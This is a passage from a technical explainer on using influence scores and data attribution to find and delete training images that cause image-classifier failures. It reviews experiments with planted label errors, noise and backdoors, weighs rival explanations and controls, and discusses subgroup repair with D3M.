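If the original network gives the mislabelled 1 a 60% probability of being a 7 and the updated copy gives it 20%, the example scores $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ and counts as harmful. A correctly labelled 1 whose probability of being a 1 rises from 50% to 80% scores $\log(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ and counts as helpful. The researchers use the copy only for scoring.

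The ordinary influence function turns out to be the first step of this procedure. At the maximum of the penalised objective its gradient is zero, which gives

$$\theta = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\,G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(F \mid \theta)$$

The unknown $\theta$ appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved by repetition: put a guess into the right-hand side, read off a better guess, and continue. Starting from $\hat\theta$, one round moves the parameters by $\frac{1}{n} G^{-1} \nabla_\theta \log p(F \mid \hat\theta)$. For a small move, the fall in an example's log-likelihood is minus its gradient times the move, so

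$$s(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(F \mid \hat\theta)^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid \hat\theta)$$

The loss is the negative log-probability, so this is Koh and Liang's removal formula with $G$ in place of the Hessian and the opposite sign. The sign flips because harmful examples have a positive $s(z)$ but a negative leave-one-out influence. Tanno and colleagues argue that running the update to the end should give more accurate scores than stopping after one round.

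As with ordinary influence scores, some examples will usually get a positive score, which marks them as harmful, even in flawless data. The procedure Tanno and colleagues describe deletes every example with a positive score, but in most of their experiments they instead delete a chosen number of the highest-scoring examples.

### Wrong labels

The first experiment includes the worked example of the 1s and 7s, which used 3,000 MNIST images, and a larger version on photographs. In the larger version, Tanno and colleagues flipped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and trained a 50-layer network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In both datasets, the resulting test errors were concentrated in the classes with flipped labels. As before, the researchers fine-tuned the original network after each deletion, and they averaged the results over five runs.

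They compared their ranking with three others. Two were versions of Koh and Liang's influence function that approximate the inverse-Hessian product in different ways. The third, SGD-influence, estimates the effect of leaving an example out by working through the steps of the training algorithm. SGD-influence took about three minutes on MNIST and 2.3 hours on CIFAR-10, using one graphics processor. The new method took 10 seconds on MNIST and 8 minutes on CIFAR-10, where the faster influence function took about twice as long.

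The flipped labels appeared earlier in the new ranking than in the others, but the images at the top had few distinct labels. Of the 16 highest-ranked MNIST images that Tanno and colleagues display, ten are labeled 1 and six are labeled 6. Of the 16 from CIFAR-10, 14 are labeled "bird" and two "cat". Deleting only the highest-ranked images would therefore remove examples from only a couple of labels. Heo and colleagues found similarly concentrated selections when they used individual scores to choose training data.

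Removing images according to any of the four rankings fixed more of the failures than removing images at random. Both methods start from the same trained network and use the same fine-tuning, so the advantage must come from the choice of images to remove. The new ranking raised accuracy on the failures the most, and the researchers report that it did so without lowering accuracy on the remaining set. These gains extended to the held-out failures.

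On MNIST, after about 1,000 deletions, each of the four rankings had also led to more fixed failures than the noise-removal reference, which was fine-tuning on data with only the flipped-label examples removed. Tanno and colleagues conclude that other harmful examples were contributing to the failures. They do not report the same result for CIFAR-10 in this experiment.

A thousand images is a third of the MNIST training set, so deleting that many removes far more than a few bad records. The ranked deletions also differ from the reference in size as well as targeting, because the reference deletes a fixed set of images while the ranked deletions continue past that point. Random removal is the only comparison matched for the number of deletions, and it does not isolate the effect of the flipped labels.

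### Images with random noise

Wrong labels are the easiest defect for an influence ranking to detect, because they contradict the right answers. Tanno and colleagues therefore also damaged the images, in two ways that had very different effects.

In the first version, the researchers corrupted 30% of the training images in four classes of each dataset (1, 6, 7 and 9 in MNIST; planes, birds, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10). They set scattered pixels to pure black or white in MNIST and added random variation to the pixel values in CIFAR-10, but left the labels correct. This corrupted about 12% of each training set, or roughly 360 digits and 6,000 photographs. They then ranked the training data using half of the test failures in the four affected classes, and deleted up to 1,000 digits or 20,000 photographs.

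Removing every corrupted, speckled image and retraining fixed few of the held-out failures, although an engineer who noticed the speckled images would probably try this first. The new ranking left out most of the corrupted images, even in a list of 20,000, yet deleting the images it did select gave the best results on the failures. Accuracy on the remaining set was about the same as with the other rankings.

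The images it selected came mainly from the other six classes, which had received no noise. Many were ambiguous, such as badly drawn digits and close-up views of vehicles. One was a labelling error in MNIST itself, a 3 labelled as a 5. Tanno and colleagues suggest that class imbalance contributed, since the noise had left fewer clean images in the four affected classes.

This experiment distinguishes visible defects from causes of failure. The method whose deletions repair the network best would score badly if it were judged by how many corrupted images it finds. The repair can also be aggressive, since the CIFAR-10 list contains 40% of the training data. Because the ranking largely avoided the corrupted images, most of what it deleted was neither mislabelled nor corrupted by the researchers.

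### Images altered to mislead a network

The second version used corruption designed to do harm. The researchers trained separate "victim" networks on clean data, then altered 30% of the training images in the same four classes to fool those networks. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises a network's loss. They then labelled each altered image with the class the victim network predicted, so a picture of a cat might be labelled a deer.

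A human would consider such an image mislabelled, so this experiment combines image corruption with wrong labels. That may be why its results look more like those of the label experiment. Most of the rankings found the altered images more often than random selection would. Deleting all the altered images produced a significant gain on the held-out failures, which did not happen in the random-noise experiment.

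Most of the rankings still beat that reference by a large margin, but the deletion sizes were again unequal. A ranking that deletes 1,000 digits removes nearly three times as many as the reference, which deletes about 360, and on CIFAR-10 the ratio is more than three to one. The result supports the claim that deleting the planted defects is not the best available repair, but it doesn't show that a ranking would beat the reference if both deleted the same number of images.

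### How many failures the ranking needs

In practice, an engineer may know of only a few failures. In another experiment with the flipped labels, Tanno and colleagues ranked the training data using smaller and smaller samples of the query failures. This time they deleted every example that scored as harmful.

On MNIST, a query set of about 20 failures, 5% of the full set, was enough for all of the rankings to do better on the held-out failures than the noise-removal reference. The rankings got worse at finding flipped labels only gradually as the query set shrank.

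Accuracy dropped most on the remaining set. With the smallest samples, the new method lost more accuracy there than the other methods did, although its accuracy never fell below theirs. This would be expected if a ranking based on a few cases picks out any training examples that conflict with those cases, including examples that support correct predictions on other inputs.

A repair based on 20 failures can look successful on the held-out failures and still leave the network no more accurate overall, because small losses on the much larger remaining set can offset the gains. If 20 failures are 5% of the query set, the full query set held about 400 images, and the failure set about 800 of the 10,000 test images. The remaining set was then more than eleven times as large as the failure set.

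The 20 failures in this test were also a favourable sample, because they came from the same test set as the held-out failures and mostly involved the same few confusions. Failures that users report may be less representative.

### A newer test with random label errors

In Tanno and colleagues' experiments, the label errors followed a pattern, and fine-tuning left the repaired network close to the original. Li and colleagues instead gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels without favouring similar classes. They trained an 18-layer network and retrained it from scratch after each deletion.

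They also used no failure set. They ranked each training image by its estimated effect on 5,000 trusted images with verified labels, 500 from each class, whether or not the network classifies those images correctly. They measured overall test accuracy, which combines any failures fixed with any correct predictions lost. The experiment therefore tests general data cleaning rather than repair of specific failures, but it provides exact figures and a comparison with removing the same number of images at random.

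Li and colleagues compared three ways of computing influence. GradSim multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the behaviour being scored, both computed on the fully trained network. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints saved during training. LiSSA approximates the inverse-Hessian formula. They combined each method with three behaviours: the loss on the trusted images, the logit of the correct class, and the hard margin between that logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

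The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting the top 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. Each figure is an average over three runs. The third column shows the share of images in the top 10% that had wrong labels.

| Method | Behaviour scored | Mislabelled share of top 10% | 10% deleted | 5% deleted | 1% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Logit | 83% | +3.20 | +1.45 | −1.57 |
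| LiSSA | Hard margin | 78% | +2.21 | +1.21 | −1.46 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 70% | +2.23 | +1.20 | −1.82 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 65% | +1.40 | +1.31 | −1.27 |
| TracIn | Loss | 54% | +1.06 | +1.30 | −1.97 |
| GradSim | Hard margin | 51% | +0.24 | +0.60 | −1.67 |
| GradSim | Loss | 51% | +0.62 | +0.22 | −2.08 |
| LiSSA | Logit | 49% | +0.11 | +0.29 | −1.64 |
| GradSim | Logit | 39% | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.79 |
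| Random removal | None | 20% | −1.67 | −0.83 | −2.58 |

With 10% deleted, TracIn gained 3.20 points when it scored examples by their influence on the logit, but only 1.06 when it used the loss, which is the usual choice. The logit's advantage is surprising because a higher logit for the correct class doesn't guarantee a better prediction. One possible reason is that the loss barely changes on images the network already classifies with confidence, so a ranking based on the loss depends mostly on the other trusted images. A ranking based on the logit reflects both kinds. In a repair, the query consists entirely of failures, where the loss responds strongly, so the logit's advantage may be smaller.

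The best behaviour depended on the method. TracIn detected wrong labels best when it used the logit, at all five noise rates tested, from 5% to 40%, and in four network designs. But the logit was the worst of the three choices for LiSSA in this experiment.

The gains at 10% follow the third column almost exactly. Deleting a list helped more when it contained more wrong labels, and deleting lists in which about half the labels were correct gave little or no improvement over the original network. In this experiment, the benefit seems to come mainly from removing bad labels. This is consistent with the MNIST result, in which the rankings overtook the noise-removal reference, because Li and colleagues deleted only 4,500 images, half the number of mislabelled ones, and did not test the reference.

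The results for 1% look odd because every deletion lowered accuracy, even when more than 99% of the deleted images had wrong labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to instability at the extreme end of the rankings. But random removal also led to lower accuracy at 1% than at 10%, and losing 450 images at random should do less damage than losing 4,500. This suggests that the retrained networks differed from the original for some reason unrelated to the deletions.

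Comparing each deletion with random removal of the same size avoids much of the problem. At 1%, every influence ranking does better than random removal, by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. At 10%, TracIn does better by 4.87 points with the logit and 2.73 with the loss. Someone who compared the 1% deletions only with the original network would wrongly conclude that removing mislabelled images does harm.

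*Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports a similar result with planted label errors in 10% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose as the researchers deleted more of the examples ranked harmful and retrained. However, they had to go through about 40% of the ranking to catch over 90% of the wrong labels. Deleting all of that 40% would remove more than three correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one.

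How much cleaning can help also depends on how much damage the errors did. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) compares several cleaning methods that don't rely on failures. On CIFAR-10, the gains from its own methods generally grew with the amount of label noise. On MNIST, all the methods changed accuracy only slightly, because there was little left to gain even when they found the mislabelled images. Some deletions lowered accuracy, which the paper attributes to aggressive filtering that removed difficult but informative images along with the mislabelled ones. Tanno and colleagues' 3,000-image version of MNIST left more room for improvement, since the network got about 8% of the test images wrong.

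### When only part of the bad data is found

TracIn's best list in the table above included only about 42% of the wrong labels, but accuracy still improved. Some defects are harder to repair when only part of the bad data is found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the bad data must be deleted to remove the damage. They planted a known defect, deleted a random 10% of the bad examples and retrained from scratch, then repeated this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.

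In one experiment, the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to confuse cats and dogs by giving half of the images in each of those classes the other class's label, which mislabelled 10% of the training set. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as they deleted more of the mislabelled images.

The other defect was a backdoor. In 500 of the 50,000 training images, Goel and colleagues turned a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and changed the label to one fixed class. A network trained on this data learns to give that class whenever the white pixels appear, regardless of the rest of the picture. Retraining brought no improvement on images with the white pixels until the researchers had found and deleted at least 80% of the altered training images. The same was true when only 0.2% of the training data carried the backdoor. In a set of medical scans, retraining also did badly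 until most of the altered images were gone.

The results differ because the bad examples duplicate one another to different degrees. In the cat and dog case, correct labels on similar images counteract every wrong label, so each deletion moves the model slightly towards the correct labels. Almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the backdoor, because clean images don't normally have the white pixels. A hundred altered images teach the model the rule about as well as 500. This is an extreme case of the amplification that Hu and colleagues analysed, in which deleting a whole cluster has a far larger effect than single deletions would suggest.

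This poses two difficulties for a ranking based on influence. First, deleting any one of the 500 images has almost no effect, so their true leave-one-out scores are close to zero, and they may rank too low to be deleted. Second, if only half of them are deleted, the repair will fail even though every deletion was correct. An engineer who saw no improvement might conclude that the ranking was wrong, when too few images had been deleted.

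Goel and colleagues revealed a random sample of the bad data, whereas an influence ranking finds a selected one, so their figures don't transfer directly to such rankings. They also left out the case where the only clue is a set of wrong predictions. A failure set drawn from normal test data would contain no trace of the backdoor anyway, since the affected network was right on 90.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images without white pixels.

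The deletions did little harm to accuracy elsewhere. Averaged over all the fractions tested, retraining without the identified images raised accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by 0.75 points in the backdoor case and 0.44 points in the cat and dog case. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the changes were +0.23 and −0.01 points. Unlike the long lists in Tanno and colleagues' experiments, these deletions contained only bad examples and never exceeded 10% of the data, so they removed little useful data.

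One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the altered images identified and without retraining. It uses the Fisher information to find parameters that matter much more for the identified bad examples than for the rest of the data, then shrinks them. It works on the backdoor because a few parameters stand out, some of them about 800 times as important for the bad examples as for the others. However, it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images in the backdoor case, by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. In the cat and dog case, no parameter stood out as much, and the method brought no improvement. None of the five methods that Goel and colleagues tested could repair both defects from a small sample of the bad data.

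## What it shows when deletion beats removing every noisy label

In the MNIST experiment with flipped labels, deleting about 1,000 top-ranked images fixed more failures than deleting every image with a planted wrong label. Tanno and colleagues infer that some failures came from harmful examples they had not planted. If they are right, correcting the known label errors is not enough to repair a model. The inference needs four premises:

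1. Fine-tuning without the planted wrong labels undoes all the damage those labels did.
2. The two repairs differ only in which images the researchers delete.
3. The extra failures that ranked deletion fixes are genuine improvements, and do not come from chance or from wrong test labels.
4. If deleting an image fixes a failure, that image helped to cause it.

Each premise is open to doubt. For example, fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned the wrong labels, and the researchers stop it after five passes through the data with no improvement on a validation set. If the network already fits most of the clean images, their gradients are small, and training may stop before all the damage is undone. A longer deletion list could then beat the reference by pushing the network harder in the opposite direction, even if the planted labels had caused every failure.

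### Natural label errors and ambiguous images

MNIST contained some wrong labels before anyone added more on purpose. One is the 3 labelled as a 5, which ranked near the top in the experiment with speckled images. But such errors are too rare to explain much. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged test images whose label was improbable according to a trained model, and showed each one to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and found 15 wrong labels among the 10,000 MNIST test images.

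At that rate, a training sample of 3,000 images would contain four or five natural errors. The true number may be higher, because the workers checked only 100 flagged images. Even ten times as many errors would make up less than 5% of a 1,000-image deletion list.

Ambiguous images are a better candidate. A badly drawn 7 that looks like a 1 has the correct label, but training on it makes the network more likely to read a real 1 as a 7. Many of the top-ranked images in the speckled-image experiment were ambiguous like this. But Tanno and colleagues show only 16 top-ranked images per dataset, which gives little idea of what a list of 1,000 or 20,000 contains. In the flipped-label experiment, the top-ranked images they show are planted errors. The images whose deletion made the method beat the reference are further down the list, and the researchers do not show them.

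### Rebalancing the classes

Deletion can also fix failures by changing how many examples each class has, even if none of the deleted examples are defective. Tanno and colleagues suggest this explanation for the speckled images.

Suppose a network gives an image odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a 7 over a 1. Deleting half of the training 7s at random and retraining changes the odds to roughly 30 to 40, so the network now predicts a 1. If the original odds are accurate, 100 test images with those odds would include 60 7s and 40 1s. The original network classifies them all as 7s and gets 40 wrong. The retrained network classifies them all as 1s, which fixes those 40 failures but creates 60 new ones.

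The result can look like a repair even though overall accuracy falls. In a test set with 800 failures and 9,200 correct predictions, the 40 fixes raise accuracy on the failures by 5 points. The 60 new errors lower accuracy on the rest by only 0.65 points, which would be hard to see on a graph.

Rebalancing can also improve accuracy on the class that does worst. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves this for support vector machines, which here place a straight boundary midway between the closest points of two classes. A larger class tends to have more extreme points, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. When both classes are large enough and one is much larger than the other, discarding examples from the larger class until the two are equal in size gives a lower worst-class error than training on all the data, even though nothing is wrong with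 the discarded examples.

This explanation fits the speckled-image result well, because most of the deleted images came from the six unaffected classes. It may also apply to the flipped labels. The top-ranked images there had very few distinct labels, so deleting a long list of them could keep shrinking the same classes after most of the wrong labels were gone.

If so, the conclusion that the failures had another cause in the data would still be true in a sense, because class proportions are a property of the data. But no individual image would be causing the failures, and deleting other images from the same classes would work as well.

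### Unequal numbers of deletions

The ranked lists also grew longer than the reference's fixed list. Random removal did worse than every ranking, so deleting more examples is unlikely to help by itself.

A longer list does allow more rebalancing, however. It also gives a ranking more chances to beat the reference, because the ranking has an accuracy value for each list length tested, while the reference has only one. The best of several noisy values will often be partly luck. All four rankings beat the reference on MNIST, which makes luck less likely, but they are not independent confirmations if they were used to repair the same networks.

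### Failures that happen by chance

The failure set contains one network's errors, and a second network trained on the same data would make somewhat different ones. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, every network misses the same 400, has an even chance of missing each of another 800, and gets the rest right. The first network then misses about 800 images, including the 400 hard ones and about half of the uncertain ones.

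A second run on unchanged data gets about 200 of those missed uncertain images right, which fixes a quarter of the failures. It also misses about 200 of the uncertain images that the first run got right, so it scores 97.8% on the remaining set (9,000 out of 9,200). Both networks are 92% accurate, but the second looks like a modest repair of the first.

Holding back half of the failures does not prevent this. The same network made both the query failures and the held-out failures, so both halves contain the same share of errors due to chance.

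Real networks behave much like this example. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports how often a rerun changes a correct prediction, averaged over ten runs on each of five image datasets. The runs are equally accurate on average, so a rerun must fix as many predictions as it breaks, on average. The last column below gives the share of failures that a rerun fixes, calculated from this equality.

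| Dataset | Accuracy | Rerun's accuracy on the remaining set | Failures fixed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 97.4% | 41% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 94.1% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 88.6% | 31% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 94.1% | 19% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 90.6% | 15% |

A much larger experiment gives a similar figure for CIFAR-10. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that miss image $i$, the expected share of failures that a rerun fixes is

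$$\frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}{\sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

Jordan's results imply about 210 for the numerator and 558 for the denominator, or 38%.

With only two classes, a rerun may fix half of the failures. Jordan's analysis assumes class-wise calibration, which holds approximately for many networks. Under this property, among images that 30% of runs call cats, about 30% are cats. Suppose a share $q$ of runs chooses one class for an image. By calibration, that class is correct with probability $q$, so a run misses the image with probability $2q(1-q)$. The probability that one run misses it and the next gets it right is $q(1-q)$, which is half as large.

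These chance gains do not carry over to new images. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in two and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.15 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.033 on unlimited similar images. Testing on fresh images therefore helps rule out luck, because a lucky rerun will show almost no improvement on them.

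Random removal and the noise-removal reference are also useful comparisons. Both involve the same kind of retraining as ranked deletion, so all three benefit from chance fixes, and much of that effect cancels when researchers compare them. It cancels fully only if all three disturb the network equally. Deleting 1,000 images that affect the network in the same direction may change it more than deleting 1,000 random ones, and more predictions on uncertain images would then switch between right and wrong.

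However, chance reshuffling loses about as many correct predictions as it gains. Tanno and colleagues report that deleting examples by their ranking did not harm accuracy on the remaining set, which is evidence against chance as the main explanation. A precise check would require counting the images whose predictions changed, because 200 losses lower the remaining-set score in the example by only 2.2 points.

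Fine-tuning should produce fewer chance fixes than a fresh run, because it starts from the parameters that made the errors. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measures the effect of a shared starting point, using another small network on CIFAR-10. Two fresh runs disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Giving them the same initial parameters reduced this to 5.7%, but giving them only the same order of training data made almost no difference. On graphics processors, runs that shared both still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because the hardware's calculations are not exactly repeatable.

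The 41% figure is therefore probably too high for Tanno and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. It is closer to the rate one would expect when researchers retrain from scratch, as Li and colleagues did. The rate also depends on other training details, such as data augmentation (randomly flipping or shifting the training images), which Tanno and colleagues did not use. Jordan found 3.5 times as much variance between runs for networks trained without augmentation as for equally accurate networks trained with it on a fifth of the data. Each repair experiment therefore needs its own reruns.

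Recent studies find large differences between training runs in other kinds of model too. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator 25 times. Retraining changed a standard image-quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same generator. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran an unchanged recipe for fine-tuning a language model and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest. Those error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, so adding more questions would not make them include the variation between runs.

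The variation can be even larger when test inputs differ from the training data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained speech-recognition models with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the word error rate was 1.1% of its average on easy recordings similar to the training data, but 18.6% on Common Voice, a different collection. The run that did best on the easy recordings did worst on Common Voice. Failures that users report may often involve unfamiliar inputs, and testing a repair on such inputs would take more runs.

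### Wrong test labels

If a test label is wrong, a network that gives the right answer counts as failing. Failure sets therefore have a higher proportion of label errors than the test sets they come from. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Using the new labels and excluding images with uncertain annotations, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one 50-layer network missed and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers missed.

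Using such failures as queries turns the repair upside down, because deletion may "fix" them by teaching the network the labellers' mistake.

Northcutt and colleagues saw a related reversal when they tested 34 existing models on ImageNet images whose labels were wrong but correctable. The models that best matched the original labels tended to do worst on the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. A ResNet-50 flagged the images and proposed the corrections, which could favour similar networks and may explain part of the reversal.

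Wrong test labels cannot explain the MNIST result. Even if all 15 errors that Northcutt and colleagues found were in the failure set, they would make up less than 2% of its roughly 800 images. Wrong labels could matter more on CIFAR-10, where Guo puts their share of the test set at 0.8%, or about 80 images. A network with 94% accuracy has 600 failures, so up to 13% of them could be right answers to mislabelled images. That percentage grows as networks improve, because they make fewer real errors while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

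### Which causes of failure deletion can reach

A failure can also have causes that no deletion would remove. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance to explain why some groups of people get less accurate predictions than others. They imagine training on many datasets drawn from the same source. For any input, the main prediction is the one most of the resulting models make. The best possible prediction is the one with the lowest expected error, given the input.

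- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because the input does not fully determine the outcome.
- **Bias** is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible one, and 0 if they agree.
- **Variance** is how often an individual model departs from the main prediction.

With two classes and no noise, the error rate on an input is

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} \text{variance} & \text{if bias} = 0 \\ 1 - \text{variance} & \text{if bias} = 1 \end{cases}$$

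If 30% of models miss an image, its bias is 0 and its variance is 0.3. If 70% miss it, the variance is again 0.3 but the bias is 1. Variance lowers the error in the second case because models that depart from a wrong main prediction are right. In the earlier example, bias or noise explains the 400 images that every network misses, and the 800 uncertain images are a matter of variance. (Chen and colleagues consider only variation due to the training data, but random starting parameters have a similar effect.)

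Chen and colleagues match each source of error to a remedy. For noise, the remedy is more information about each case, such as additional medical measurements. High variance often means there is too little data, so the remedy is more examples. When they predicted who earns over $50,000 a year, the gap between men and women in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. High bias means the model class is too rigid to fit the data, so the remedy is a more flexible one.

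Deletion cannot supply missing information or data, although it can help a small group indirectly by shrinking competing groups. If the model is too rigid, deletion mostly moves errors from one group to another, as with the straight boundary in Nahin and colleagues' artificial data.

Wrong training labels count toward bias or variance here, not the noise term, even though they are usually called "label noise". Consistent mistakes, such as many 1s labelled as 7s, can create bias by changing the main prediction, while scattered mistakes mostly add variance. Deleting mislabelled examples can reduce both, as can deleting misleading images with correct labels.

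It is hard to tell how much of a given failure set is due to noise, bias or variance. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is usually not available, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Comparing two models is easier because, as Chen and colleagues note, the noise is the same for both, so researchers can estimate the difference in bias without knowing the amount of noise. A repair experiment could use that estimate to check whether deletion had reduced bias.

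### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each rival explanation predicts a different result in a suitable control experiment.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Damage left after fine-tuning | Retrain from scratch after both kinds of deletion | The ranking loses its lead over the reference |
| Natural label errors | Have people check the training labels, then delete all planted and natural errors | This larger clean-up does as well as the ranking |
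| Rebalancing | Delete the planted errors plus random images, so that each class loses as many images as under the ranking | The random choices do as well as the ranking |
| Unequal numbers | Delete the planted errors plus random images from any class, up to the same total | The random choices do as well as the ranking |
| Chance errors | Retrain on unchanged data with new seeds, and test every model on fresh images | Reruns fix as many failures as the ranking, and neither does better on fresh images |
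| Wrong test labels | Have people check the failures before ranking | The ranking loses its lead on failures with verified labels |

The rebalancing control is especially useful because it also deletes the same number of images as the ranking does. If the ranking still does better, the choice of individual images must matter, whether because they are mislabelled, ambiguous or harmful in some other way.

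Keeping only the failures that several networks share helps exclude chance errors, but it can also favor images with wrong labels. In Guo's figures, the images that many networks miss are the most likely to be mislabeled, so people would need to check the labels after this selection.

The number of runs matters too. In the earlier example, about 200 of the 400 held-out failures are uncertain images, and a fresh run has an even chance of fixing each one. If errors are independent, as Jordan found they nearly are, the number fixed per run has a standard deviation of about 7 images, or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a lead of less than about two points could easily be luck.

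Comparing methods on the same test images removes another source of variation. Prastalo and Jablonka repeated their chemistry experiments with three splits of the data into training and test sets. How much the models disagreed depended on the split, but methods that resampled the training data, such as bagging (averaging models trained on different resamples), reduced the disagreement in every split.

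A more direct test of Tanno and colleagues' inference would not plant any label errors. Researchers would train a new network on the clean data, collect its failures, rank the training images by their influence on those failures, and delete the most influential ones. If this fixed more held-out failures than randomly deleting the same number of images from each class, planted labels could not be the reason.

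## Experiments on subgroups that fail without planted defects

Many classifiers fail mainly on one kind of input. A network that classifies people in photographs as young or old may do badly on old women if most of the old people in its training data are men, because it learns a spurious correlation between gender and age. This can happen even when every label is correct. Several teams have tried to repair such failures by deleting training examples, so their experiments can show whether deletion does more than remove planted errors.

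### Scoring examples by their effect on each group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) deletes the training examples that do most harm to the groups where a classifier performs worst. An earlier paper, *Better than Balancing*, also used data attribution for this purpose. D3M needs a group label, such as "old woman", for each validation example, but no group labels for the much larger training set.

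The method assumes that a network's confidence in the right answer is a sum of contributions from the training examples:

$$\log\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)} \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $p(z)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label of validation example $z$, and $\tau_i(z)$ is the contribution of training example $i$. A negative $\tau_i(z)$ marks training example $i$ as harmful to $z$.

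Jain and colleagues estimate the contributions with TRAK, an attribution method similar to Koh and Liang's formula. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection and replaces the Hessian with a small matrix built from the training gradients. The researchers average the scores over 100 trained networks, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one network's chance errors.

They then average each training example's contributions over the validation examples in a group $g$, which gives $\tau_i(g)$, and combine the groups into one score:

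$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

The weight increases with $\ell_g$, the ordinary network's average loss on the group. Suppose the only two groups are old women, with a loss of 1.5, and old men, with a loss of 0.2. Their weights, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^{0.2}$, are 79% and 21% of the total. A training photograph that contributes −0.02 to old women and +0.05 to old men then scores about −0.005, whereas with equal weights it would score +0.015.

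D3M deletes every training example with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest. It would delete this photograph, even though the photograph helps one group more than it harms the other. The photograph lies in what Nahin and colleagues call a trade-off region, but merging the group scores into one number makes this impossible to see.

If contributions added up, the best possible deletion would remove every example with a negative score. On one dataset, Jain and colleagues found that the best number to delete was slightly lower than that. The assumption therefore held fairly well there, but it failed badly in some of Heo and colleagues' experiments.

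### Gains in the worst group and losses elsewhere

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks. None has planted label errors, but people did shape some of the group sizes.

- **CelebA-Age** asks whether a celebrity in a photograph is young or old. The researchers sampled the training data so that young women and old men outnumber young men and old women by four to one.
- **CelebA-Blond** asks whether the person is blond. Women make up 94% of the people labelled blond.
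- **Waterbirds** asks whether a bird is a land or water species. Most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water.
- **MultiNLI** asks whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the repair. Balanced accuracy is the average over all groups, weighted equally. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average over all groups except the worst.

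| Dataset | Worst group | Balanced accuracy | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7 → 75.6 | 78.0 → 81.1 | 85.1 → 82.9 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 → 90.0 | 82.6 → 91.1 | 94.8 → 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 → 87.2 | 83.4 → 91.5 | 91.9 → 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 → 76.0 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 83.7 → 82.8 |

(For MultiNLI, the appendix gives 75.5 for the worst group after repair, and the last column uses that figure.)

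Random changes in which examples the network gets wrong are unlikely to explain gains of 9 to 44 points. Unlike a failure set, a group such as old women also includes examples the network got right, so if a rerun fixes some errors and introduces others, the group's accuracy stays roughly the same.

The evidence that the repair preserves accuracy elsewhere is weaker. Jain and colleagues say that their approach can preserve "natural accuracy", the accuracy on data with the usual mix of groups. But for these four tasks, both the preprint and the published version, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, report balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy rose on every dataset, mostly because the worst group improved. The other groups lost 2.2 points on CelebA-Age, 3.4 on CelebA-Blond and 0.9 on MultiNLI, and gained only on Waterbirds. If a different group became the worst one after the repair,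 the groups that had been doing well lost slightly more.

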